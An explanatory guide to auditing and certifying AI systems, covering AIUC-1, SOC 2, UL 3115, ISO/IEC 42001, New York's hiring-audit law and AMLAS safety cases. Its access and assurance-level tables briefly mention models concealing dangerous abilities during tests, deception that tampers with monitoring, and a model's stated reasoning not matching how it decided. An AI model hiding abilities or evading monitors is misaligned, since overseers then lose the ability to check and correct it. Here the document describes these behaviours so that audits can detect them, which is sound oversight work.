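According to the accounting firm Sensiba, an engagement begins with a meeting to define the agent, review its architecture and agree what evidence the auditor needs. Auditors then review the operational controls once a year. Technical testing takes place at the start and at least every three months afterwards, much more often than in most certification schemes.

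Schellman was the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor. Sensiba gained full accreditation on 4 November 2026 (Sensiba, 2026), and BSI offers the audit of operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). Accounts differ on who runs the technical tests, so a buyer should ask who tested the agent. Cabahu says the auditors do, whereas the security specialist Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC runs them, while the auditor collects evidence and writes the report.

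A certificate covers only the agents it names. KPMG's covers aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's staff by voice to record their expertise. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli, quoted by CFO Dive, called the certificate "evidence of rigor" but said that it doesn't eliminate risk. Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define an AI agent, so vendors can choose what they submit and which tools and data the audit includes. The standard lacks this definition although AIUC proposes one to financial regulators in its consultation response.

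AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. It therefore gains when more agents are certified, and no outside accreditation body checks its work. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, since AIUC loses money if a certified agent causes an insured loss. This argument is fair where AIUC has insured the agent and the harm is likely to lead to a claim, but much weaker where a customer is wrongly refused £30 and gives up. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, added AIUC-1 certification to its STAR registry. The listing makes certificates easier to find, but it isn't accreditation.

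### Pairing AIUC-1 with SOC 2

Many technology companies already give their customers a SOC 2 report, which contains a licensed independent accountant's opinion on the company's controls but does not certify a product. The accountant examines the controls against criteria owned by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The examination can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, according to a public comment submitted to the CPPA, California's privacy regulator. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

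On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering. It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

The two parts complement each other. For the refund agent, a SOC 2 examination could establish who can edit its instructions and whether the retailer removes former employees' access to the payment system. The AIUC-1 tests could establish whether a customer can talk the agent into an unauthorised payment. The AIUC-1 part still includes tests every three months, while companies usually renew a SOC 2 report once a year, so a reader needs to check the dates of both. "Comprehensive" seems too strong for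 a review that consists largely of checking controls, because an agent with excellent controls can still misjudge which parcels arrived damaged.

The AICPA gains a new line of work for accountants. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA argues in the Journal of Accountancy that accountants' credibility and skills make them well placed to do it. AIUC gains an association with a licensed profession that already has the clients. Some accounting firms also sell their own alternatives. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* describes one, the AI Risk Report, which PwC prepares under AICPA standards.

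The AICPA is taking comments on proposed new SOC 2 criteria until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). KPMG expects the new criteria to cover AI. In November, the AICPA also proposed changes to how a SOC 2 report describes the system under examination (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Anyone who agrees a SOC 2 scope now should therefore state which edition of the criteria applies.

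### UL 3115, a scheme for products

UL, a testing firm best known for electrical safety, published the 69-page document UL 3115 on 31 October 2025 and began certifying products against it three days later, according to AI CERTS's *UL 3115*. A certificate lasts three years, with a yearly surveillance audit to check that the product still conforms. UL designed the scheme to supplement the existing standards for many kinds of product that use AI, so the truck's manufacturer would still need to meet the machinery standards.

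UL wrote the requirements and earns fees from testing against them. AI CERTS reports that the US and Canadian standards bodies have listed a joint project to develop a consensus standard. If the project succeeds, UL will have shaped the standard, but rival laboratories may be able to test against it too. Three years is reasonable for a truck whose network stays frozen, provided the annual check confirms the version, but too long for a refund agent whose language model changes every few months.

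### Levels of access and the claims they support

A standard determines what needs evidence, but the assessor can collect that evidence only with enough access. The UK government lists access to information among the main problems in its assurance market.

| Access | What the assessor can do | Claim that this can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Chat with the refund agent as a customer | The agent resisted the tricks that the assessor tried on certain dates |
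| Test interface, with safeguards on or off | Repeat the tricks after switching off the payment checks | How much protection comes from the model and how much from the checks |
| Logs and incident records | Compare a sample of real conversations with the refunds paid | How often the agent made mistakes in actual use |
| Training and test data | Look for the same warehouse in both sets of the truck's images | The test images were new to the network and included crouching workers |
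| Weights (the model's parameters) | Study the model's internal activity, or retrain a copy to bring out hidden abilities | The model probably lacks a dangerous ability, and isn't merely concealing it during tests |
| Staff interviews and decision records | Ask testers about abandoned tests and overruled objections | The company follows its written procedures |

More access isn't always more useful. An assurance provider would learn a lot about the retailer's refunds from six months of the refund agent's logs, but little from the weights of its language model. The logs should record what the agent did, including each tool call and its result. AIUC warns against relying on the model's own account of its reasoning, which may not match how it reached the decision.

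Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI developers, each combining access, time and method. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; test interface, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
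| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, logs, safety documents and staff | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results | Problems in systems outside the sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
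| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL describes how confident readers can be in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could reach AAL-3 and conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor. A SIL, by contrast, grades the safety function itself.

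The largest practical difference is between the first two levels. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements, and might conclude after three weeks that it found no evidence of a particular ability. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one in use. It could then conclude that the company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules.

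The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible, though perhaps achievable during 2027 with heavy investment. The costs are loose estimates, and nobody has shown by experiment how much more an AAL-2 audit finds. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR, AIUC and UL Solutions, and would benefit from more auditing. Still, the distinction between accepting a client's statements and checking them is sound, and it applies equally to a small job like the refund agent.

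### Confidentiality, publication and refusal

Clients have good reasons to protect some evidence. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the retailer's logs contain personal data. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from company takeovers, where a "clean team" reads secret documents in a controlled environment and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Assessors can also work on the client's premises or on monitored laptops.

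The assessor's tests also need protection, because a client that can watch them can train its system to pass them next time. One solution is a secure enclave, a part of a chip that keeps data and programs hidden even from the computer's owner. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but only on small systems outside normal service.

The contract should set the terms of publication before anyone knows the result. At present, AI developers can often influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary or redacted version. A provider should also set a deadline for the client's comments, so that the client can't block publication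 by prolonging its review, and should allow redactions only for secrets and personal data.

If a company refuses access without good reason, the paper recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference, and cites the rules of financial auditing as a precedent. Those rules are a little milder. Under the international standard ISA 705, a financial auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. Auditors give an adverse opinion only when the evidence shows that the accounts are seriously wrong. The milder rule seems fairer for AI as well, because the company may be protecting a trade secret rather than hiding a fault. In either case, the report has to state what the client withheld, because an assessor who sees no evidence will find no problems even if they exist.

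### How a narrow scope defeated New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and sex category:

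impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool recommends 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

The scope has several gaps. The required calculation leaves out age and disability. The rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. This law doesn't require an employer that finds a disparity to act on it, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

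The most damaging gap is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The city's rules apply only if the tool's output replaces or overrules human judgement, or counts for more than any other criterion. An employer can therefore conclude that it is exempt because its recruiters make the real decision, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers couldn't conclude that the others had broken the law, because they couldn't tell from outside whether an employer hadn't used such a tool, had decided it was exempt, or had ignored the law.

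Nearly all of the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to decide the law didn't apply to them. Fines start at only $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). Better auditors would not have solved this, because most employers never published an audit.

### What the Center for Democracy and Technology recommends

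Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says the New York law appears too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It warns that third-party assessment can fail by overlooking the most important causes of risk, neglecting the harms that affect people most, or protecting AI companies more than the public. A good scheme therefore has to cover the main ways a system causes harm, include the people it harms, and serve them at least as well as it serves the company that pays. The organisation's earlier report, *Assessing AI* (2025), says assessors should be impartial and free from limits on what they investigate or how they describe their findings.

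In the refund agent example, the retailer loses money to fraud but saves money when the agent wrongly refuses a refund. If the retailer alone chooses the scope, it is likely to pay for tests for fraud and leave out tests for wrongful refusals. The assurance provider should insist on testing both.

Every commercial assessment has limits, because the parties have to agree a price. A workable compromise is to keep a reserve in the budget so that the assessor can extend the work when the evidence points to a new problem, and to list every exclusion in the published result.

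### Two example scopes

A scope for the truck might read:

> The assessor will examine the camera-based stopping function of truck model T1, comprising the camera, the onboard computer, neural network version 4.2 and the brakes, as installed in Hall A of one named warehouse. The claim is that the truck stops before touching a person who is standing, walking or crouching in its path, with fewer than one dangerous failure per million operating hours. It applies at speeds up to 2 metres per second, with loads up to 1,000 kilograms, on a dry floor and in lighting of 100 to 1,000 lux. The assessor will use IEC 62061 for the conventional parts and ISO/IEC TR 5469 as guidance for the network. The manufacturer will provide the hazard analysis, the training and test images, the network's weights, all test results, including failed and abandoned runs, a truck for testing on site, and private interviews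 with the test engineers. The assessment covers deliberate attempts to hide a person from the camera, but not theft of the truck, route planning or other warehouses. The assessor may publish the conclusion, the operating conditions and a list of any evidence withheld. Any change to the network, camera, brakes or lighting requires a review before the truck returns to service.

A scope for the refund agent needs more detail about software and permissions, along the lines that AIUC recommends for agents:

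> The assessor will examine the retailer's refund agent as UK customers use it, in English by chat and email. The assessment covers the named version of the language model, the retailer's instructions to it, the refund policy, the order and payment tools, the agent's access rights and the £100 limit above which an employee must approve a refund. It excludes credit decisions and telephone calls. The claims are that the agent never pays above the limit without approval, never pays for an order that doesn't exist, never discloses another customer's order, and wrongly refuses fewer than 1% of valid requests. The assessor will judge the controls against the edition of AIUC-1 in force on the start date, and individual decisions against the refund policy and consumer law. The retailer will provide a test copy of the agent with identical settings, six months of conversation and payment logs, records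 of complaints, and interviews with customer-service staff and the engineers who maintain the agent. The assessor will not have the model's weights or training data, and will make no claim about the model in other uses. The assessor may extend the work if the logs reveal another serious harm, and may publish a summary in which the retailer can correct only factual errors. A change to the model, instructions, tools, access rights or limit requires a review of the affected claims.

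## Auditing an organisation's AI management system

The assessment of the refund agent covers one system. A business partner may instead want to know whether the retailer manages all its AI competently, including tools it hasn't bought yet. The usual evidence for this is a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the IEC published in December 2023 for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. The standard has the same basic structure as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, so a company that already follows one of those can reuse many of its procedures.

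### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

Senior managers must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and set objectives. The organisation then assesses the risks of its AI and, separately, the impact of each system on people and society. The retailer might concentrate on fraud in its risk assessment, but in its impact assessment it has to consider the customer who is wrongly refused £30.

The organisation chooses controls to deal with the problems it has identified. Annex A of the standard contains 38 controls under nine objectives (Sigman, 2025, *ISO 42001*). They cover subjects such as data, suppliers, AI system development and information for users. A statement of applicability records which controls apply and the reasons for including or excluding each one. The organisation must also monitor its AI, audit itself, have managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong.

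Anyone who relies on a certificate should ask for the statement of applicability, because it defines what the certificate covers. The retailer might exclude the controls on training data because it rents its language model. That is reasonable for the model, but not for the past conversations that the retailer's engineers use to adjust and test the agent.

The standard leaves most of the difficult decisions to the organisation. It sets no maximum error rate and prescribes no particular tests. One retailer could aim to refuse fewer than 1% of valid refunds and another fewer than 10%, and both could earn a certificate if they justified their target, measured their performance against it and acted on the results. Even the amount of documentation depends on the organisation's size and complexity, according to DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*.

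### The application and stage 1

In its application, the retailer states the scope it wants, its sites, the work it outsources and the names of any consultants who helped build its management system. The certification body uses these details to plan the audits and choose a team. It tells the retailer who the auditors are early enough for the retailer to object to one of them.

It must also ask whether the retailer wants to withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. Under the rules that NABCB reprints from ISO/IEC 42006, if the auditors can't do their job without this material, the audit can't take place until the retailer arranges access.

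In stage 1 the auditors mostly read documents, including the policy, the risk and impact assessments, the statement of applicability and the records of internal audits. They also interview senior managers. Stage 1 usually takes two days, according to LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*. The auditors are checking whether the company is ready for a full audit. If the company wrote its procedures last month and nobody has used them yet, the auditors will have no records to examine in stage 2.

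In stage 1, the auditors point out weaknesses that could become formal findings, and the certification body reviews their report before going ahead with stage 2. Companies typically have 4 to 12 weeks between the stages to fix problems, according to *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025). If the gap is longer than six months, they may have to repeat stage 1.

### Stage 2 for the refund agent

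In stage 2 the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and examine samples of records.

A good way to audit the refund agent is to pick one refund from the payment log, such as £140 paid on 3 March, and work backwards. An employee should have approved it because it is above the £100 limit. The auditor asks to see that approval, then the version of the agent's instructions in use that day, the name of the manager who released that version, and the test results the manager saw. The tests should cover the dangers listed in the risk assessment. The auditor can then work forwards, checking who monitors refunds, whether complaints lead to changes, and how the retailer will remove the agent's access to the payment system when it retires the agent.

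The auditor should choose which refund to examine, because the retailer could pick one with perfect paperwork. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a guide from the client accompanies each auditor unless the lead auditor and the client agree otherwise. They should agree that the guide will not attend interviews with the people who test the agent.

LRQA warns its clients that an audit based on samples can miss problems. Suppose the retailer's staff changed the agent's instructions 200 times in a year and skipped the approval step 10 times. An auditor who checks 10 changes at random has about a 59% chance of seeing only approved ones. Checking 30 changes reduces that to about 19%.

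### Major and minor findings

Auditors call a failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity and grade it major or minor. LRQA calls a nonconformity major if part of the management system is missing or not in use, or if the evidence raises significant doubt about whether the organisation can keep to its policy, objectives or the law. A minor one is a weakness that has not yet done much damage to the system. An auditor might grade nonconformities involving the refund agent as follows.

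| Evidence the auditor asks for | Probably minor | Probably major |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | The yearly review is a month late | Nobody has considered customers who are wrongly refused |
| Records of changes to the agent | One change in the sample was tested but lacks a signature | Engineers routinely change the instructions without tests or approval |
| Approvals of refunds above £100 | One record lacks the approver's job title | The agent has paid such refunds without approval for months, and nobody noticed |
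| Complaints about refusals | A few replies were late | Nobody analyses the complaints, although the retailer's procedure requires it |
| Notices from the model's supplier | They go to one employee, with no substitute during holidays | The supplier replaced the model and the retailer has no way of finding out |
| Internal audit and management review | The minutes omit a deadline for one action | Neither has taken place |

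The grade of a finding depends more on the state of the management system than on the size of the loss. If the agent mistakenly paid out £5,000 but the retailer noticed that afternoon, found the cause and fixed it, the auditor may have nothing major to report. Wrongly refusing 4% of valid refunds becomes a finding if the retailer's own limit is 1% and nobody has acted, or if it shows that the retailer can't meet its legal duties. However, the audit is not a full check of legal compliance, as a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 makes clear.

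Auditors may not record a nonconformity as an "opportunity for improvement" or suggest its cause. If the retailer and the auditors can't resolve a dispute over a finding, the lead auditor records the disagreement and refers it to the certification body.

### The decision and the next three years

Before granting the certificate, the certification body must verify that the client has corrected every major nonconformity. For minor nonconformities, it needs only an acceptable plan for correcting them. If it can't verify the major corrections within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2 before recommending certification.

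The certificate lasts three years, subject to surveillance audits. The first must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires at least one surveillance audit per calendar year, while LRQA normally visits every six months. Surveillance auditors always look at internal audits, complaints and changes, but they check only a sample of the Annex A controls, as Sigman notes. They may therefore spend little time on the refund agent in a given year, even if the retailer has changed the agent's language model twice.

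If LRQA's auditors report a major nonconformity at this point, they normally return within three months to check the correction. A certification body must suspend the certificate of a client that seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or that refuses audits. It can also audit with little or no notice after a complaint or a significant change.

Auditors examine the whole management system again before the three-year certificate expires. If the client hasn't corrected its major nonconformities by the expiry date, the certificate lapses.

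### How long an audit takes

ISO/IEC 42006 bases audit time on the number of people involved in developing, running and overseeing AI. The detailed rules are in an annex that ISO sells with the standard and leaves out of its free preview. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives figures that the firm attributes to the standard, including these:

| People involved in AI | Auditor-days for an AI user, developer or provider | Auditor-days for an AI producer | Auditor-days for a client with several roles |
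|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 6 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| 126–175 | 9 | 13 | 17.5 |

Sensiba describes a producer as responsible for the full lifecycle of a product or service that uses AI, from design to deployment.

Suppose the retailer has 24 full-time employees who work on AI, ten supervisors who each spend a fifth of their time reviewing the agent's refunds, and contractors whose hours add up to four full-time jobs. Part-time work counts in proportion, so the total is 24 + 2 + 4 = 30 people. The audit takes 6 auditor-days if the retailer counts only as a user of AI, but 11.5 if it has several roles, for example because it built the refund agent and uses other companies' software. A buyer comparing quotes should therefore check which roles each certifier assumes the buyer has.

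Certifiers then adjust the basic figure. Ireland's national certifier, NSAI, applies percentages for regulated sectors, complex systems, sensitive uses and reliance on third parties. If the retailer's dependence on an outside language model added 10%, the 11.5 auditor-days would become 12.65, or about 13. Stage 1 would take two of these, leaving 11 for stage 2, or five and a half days for a team of two, including time to write the report. Surveillance audits each take a third of the initial time, according to Tamura, so each would need a little over four auditor-days.

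Standards differ on whether a technical expert's time counts towards the duration of an audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 excludes it, whereas ISO/IEC 42006 says that its audit-time figures cover the audit team and any technical experts on site. Hiring a machine-learning specialist may therefore reduce the time auditors themselves spend, so a client should ask how much of the quoted time is for auditors.

Headcount is a fair measure of how many procedures and interviews an audit must cover, but it doesn't reflect possible harm well. A five-person company whose AI agent handles a million refunds a year might get an audit of 3.5 to 6.5 days before adjustments. A retailer with 150 people working on AI would get a longer audit even if its software only recommended shoes.

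### The PIP breast implants

Auditors can complete all of this without sending the refund agent a message. The "functional testing" in LRQA's audits covers controls, committees and procedures, not the AI. DNV's *Navigating AI Governance and Assurance* sensibly describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a tool for governing processes and contrasts it with the EU AI Act, which focuses on products. But it also claims that the standard helps organisations demonstrate that their AI systems are trustworthy, and an audit of processes can provide only indirect evidence of that.

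The case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, shows how badly a product can differ from its paperwork. TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body, responsible for auditing its quality system, examining the product's design and carrying out surveillance. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had used substandard industrial silicone in implants that thousands of women had received.

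One of these women, Elisabeth Schmitt, had her implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany, since PIP had become insolvent (Irish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*). The German court asked the EU's highest court whether a notified body had to examine devices, check the manufacturer's business records or make unannounced inspections, either routinely or at least when it had cause for suspicion (Henderson Chambers, *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland*, 2017).

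In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the medical devices directive imposed no general duty to do any of these things. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to ensure compliance. It also had some discretion over how to work, subject to a duty of due diligence, according to Bristows' *Case analysis Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*. The court left it to national law to determine when patients could claim damages from an auditor.

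The ruling interprets a law on medical devices and doesn't bind firms that certify AI management systems. But it exposes a weakness that ISO/IEC 42001 audits share. A duty to investigate suspicious evidence has little effect if the client controls what the auditor sees, and clients normally know audit dates in advance. The retailer could show auditors a carefully tested version of the refund agent while customers used a cheaper model that nobody had approved.

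Records from outside the client's control are the best protection. PIP's purchase records could have shown whether it was buying enough approved silicone for the number of implants it sold. For the refund agent, an auditor with no knowledge of machine learning can compare the model supplier's bills with the version named in the retailer's documents, and check that the bills roughly match the number of conversations.

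Unannounced visits also help, although they cost more and disrupt the client's work. EU rules later provided for unannounced audits of medical device makers, but a proposed reform would largely abolish them, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. TÜV-Verband represents companies that sell these audits and so has an interest in keeping them, but the PIP case supports its argument.

People harmed by a certified company's AI should not count on the certifier's insurance. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to insure against injury, damage and financial loss in proportion to their clients' turnover, but specifies that this is not product liability cover.

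### What process audits catch that tests miss

Defenders of process audits can reply that tests have the opposite weakness. A test covers only one version of the refund agent, at the time of testing. The agent might pass every test in May, but in June the only engineer who understands it might resign or the supplier might replace the model. An auditor who asks who would notice such a change, and what they would do, can find out that nobody is prepared for it before it causes any wrong refunds. The Health and Safety Executive's study gives this argument some support, since a fifth of its incidents stemmed from later changes, which a good change procedure is meant to control.

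A small experiment suggests that the two methods find different faults. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt a program that recognises emotions in faces and assessed its reliability and fairness against a detailed catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The first assessment showed that the data contained too little information about race and age to judge fairness. Technical tests then revealed further problems, including inconsistent performance. Accuracy improved after the researchers changed the data and model. However, they assessed their own work on a single system, and the catalogue is much more technical than ISO/IEC 42001, so the result is weak evidence of how much a typical management system audit would find.

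It is harder to tell whether certification itself makes companies better at managing AI. Careful companies are more likely to apply, so certified companies might have fewer incidents than others even if the audits achieved nothing. Following the same companies before and after certification would be more informative, but few can have completed a three-year cycle because the standard dates from December 2023. Certification bodies could help by publishing anonymised figures on major nonconformities, how long clients took to correct them, and how often the same problems returned.

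## Assessing the safety case for one AI system

An assessor judging a single system, rather than the company behind it, usually checks whether the argument in the developer's safety case holds and whether the evidence is good enough.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false, such as "the truck stops before touching a person in its path". Evidence is the material that supports the claim, including test results, measurements and inspection records. The argument is the reasoning for why anyone who accepts the evidence should also accept the claim. DNV's *AssuranceOps* compares the three to a case in court, which is apt because exhibits prove little until someone explains how they connect.

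No single test can show that the truck is safe, so its manufacturer splits the top claim into smaller ones. The truck will stop in time if the camera network detects the person far enough away, the signal reaches the brakes quickly enough, the brakes are strong enough and the truck isn't going too fast. Engineers can test each of these conditions separately. An assessor should also question the split itself, because even if all four claims are true, the truck could be unsafe if its safety depends on something they leave out.

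Many developers draw the safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, context and assumptions. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developer keeps dividing claims until each one is small enough for evidence to support it directly. An assessor has good reason to check the assumptions early, because the argument fails if one of them is false.

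### AMLAS and its six stages

Paterson and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for assuring the machine-learning part of a larger system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out its six stages, which run alongside development.

| Stage | What the developer does | Example from the truck |
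|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Works out from the system's hazards what the learned part must do | Decides how the camera network contributes to stopping in time |
| 2. Requirements | Turns this into measurable performance and robustness | Sets a detection distance that holds for every posture and light level |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks three separate sets of data | Gathers images for training, for the developers' own tests and for final verification |
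| 4. Learning | Trains several models, selects one and records the reasons | Explains the choice of network version 4.2 |
| 5. Verification | Tests the chosen model on data its developers haven't seen | Tries to make the network miss people |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the model inside the finished system and plans how to monitor it | Repeats the tests on the truck's own computer |

Each stage produces part of the argument, and a failure at one stage can send the developer back to an earlier one. Hawkins and colleagues insist that the people who train the model must know nothing about the verification data. Otherwise they could correct the network's errors on those particular images without fixing the general weakness that causes them.

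The deployment stage matters because a model can change when it is built into the product. Small onboard computers often need a compressed version of the network, with its parameters rounded to fewer digits, and this version may miss people that the original detected. Using the system can also reveal new hazards. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that correctly identified cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. The original hazard analysis had not included this danger.

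AMLAS records the correctness of the whole system's hazard analysis as an assumption, so an assessor has to check that analysis by other means. It was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release. It does not directly apply to systems that learn by trial and reward, so *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) presents an adapted version for them.

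A more practical weakness of AMLAS is that it requires numbers but can't supply them. Paterson and colleagues list how to choose precise safety metrics among the open questions. In their example of a car that must recognise stop signs, they combine separate requirements for missed signs, false detections and position into one average score of at least 0.90. They say the developer must also show that this threshold satisfies all three requirements. An assessor should insist on this evidence, because a good average can hide a dangerous number of missed signs.

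### How far ahead the truck must detect a person

The top claim, taken from the truck's agreed scope, is that the truck stops before touching a person in its path, with fewer than one dangerous failure per million operating hours. In this design, the camera alone triggers the brakes, without a separate laser scanner. The truck travels at up to 2 metres per second. Suppose the camera takes 10 pictures a second and the software brakes when two out of three consecutive pictures show a person. Three pictures take 0.3 seconds. Adding 0.1 seconds for computing and 0.1 seconds for the brakes to engage gives a reaction time of 0.5 seconds.

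With braking at 1 metre per second squared, the truck needs

2 × 0.5 + 2² / (2 × 1) = 1 + 2 = 3 metres

This is enough only for a person who stands still in front of a truck with good brakes. For a margin, suppose that a full load and worn brakes reduce the deceleration to 0.8, which lengthens the braking distance from 2 to 2.5 metres. The truck now takes 3 seconds to stop, including the reaction time, and a person walking towards it at 1 metre per second covers another 3 metres. The network may also misjudge the person's position by 0.5 metres. The total is

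1 + 2.5 + 3 + 0.5 = 7 metres

The manufacturer can now write a requirement for the camera network:

> When a standing, walking or crouching person in the truck's path comes within 7 metres, the network detects them in at least two of the next three pictures and places them within 0.5 metres of their true position. This applies in lighting of 100 to 1,000 lux, in any clothing, and with up to half the body hidden.

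The requirement also needs a failure rate. If people enter the truck's path 10 times an hour, a limit of one failure in a million hours means missing at most one person in 10 million. The network's own limit has to be stricter, because the brakes and electronics can fail too.

An ordinary accuracy target falls far short of this, as a published example shows. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for cars that they built and tested in a simulator. They allowed its network to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. If the truck's network missed a person in 7% of pictures, and the misses were independent, it would fail the two-out-of-three rule about once in 70 encounters. In practice the misses would tend to cluster, so the failure rate would probably be higher.

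Borg and colleagues partly dealt with this by adding a requirement for sequences. In 99% of five-picture sequences, the network may miss a pedestrian in no more than one picture. A requirement for sequences would also be better for the truck, but with a far stricter percentage.

False alarms need a limit too. Borg and colleagues rated unnecessary braking as potentially fatal, because a driver can't counteract it. A truck that stops suddenly for a shadow could drop its load, and if this kept happening, the warehouse staff might look for a way to switch the camera off.

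### From the requirement to data and evidence

Hawkins and colleagues ask whether data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Relevant images for the truck come from a camera mounted at the same height as the truck's, in a warehouse with similar shelves and lamps. Accurate labels mark the part of the body nearest to the truck, even if that is an outstretched arm, and follow a clear rule for people half hidden by a pallet. In an eye-scan study they cite, a model's errors fell by 30% after specialists settled disagreements about the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote.

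To check completeness, the manufacturer lists the ways in which people's appearance varies:

- three postures: standing, walking and crouching
- four kinds of clothing: high-visibility, light, dark and patterned
- three bands of lighting between 100 and 1,000 lux
- three degrees of concealment: fully visible, a quarter hidden and half hidden

This gives 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations. The number grows quickly with more detail, and a similar list for road signs in Hawkins and colleagues' guidance has 16,856. Balance means having enough images of the rare combinations, even though most workers in a real warehouse are standing or walking in good light.

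The finished case links each smaller claim to evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | What the assessor should check |
|---|---|---|
| The network detects people at 7 metres | Results on the verification images, and staged encounters with dummies in Hall A | Whether all 108 combinations appear, and whether the developers had seen the images |
| The brakes engage within 0.5 seconds | Timing measurements on the truck | The slowest result as well as the average |
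| The truck slows by at least 0.8 metres per second squared | Brake tests with worn brakes and a load of 1,000 kilograms | Whether the test floor was as smooth as the floor of Hall A |
| The truck stays within its speed and lighting limits | Tests of the speed limiter, and of a light sensor that stops the truck | What happens when one lamp fails and leaves a dark patch |
| The network in service is the one tested | Version records, and tests repeated on the truck's computer | Whether anyone compressed the network after verification |

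Suppose the manufacturer reports that the network met the two-out-of-three rule in 99.9% of 20,000 test sequences. The assessor sorts the sequences by combination and finds that a photographer staged all the crouching scenes on one sunny afternoon with the loading doors open, so they all fall in the brightest band. Crouching accounts for 36 of the 108 combinations, and 24 of those have no data. The 99.9% score is correct, but it doesn't measure how the network performs when a worker crouches in a dim aisle.

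The assessor should reject the claim as written. The manufacturer can either stage more scenes or install lamps and restrict the claim to bright light. Even if its tests cover every combination, the manufacturer must also calculate how many encounters would support a failure rate of one in 10 million.

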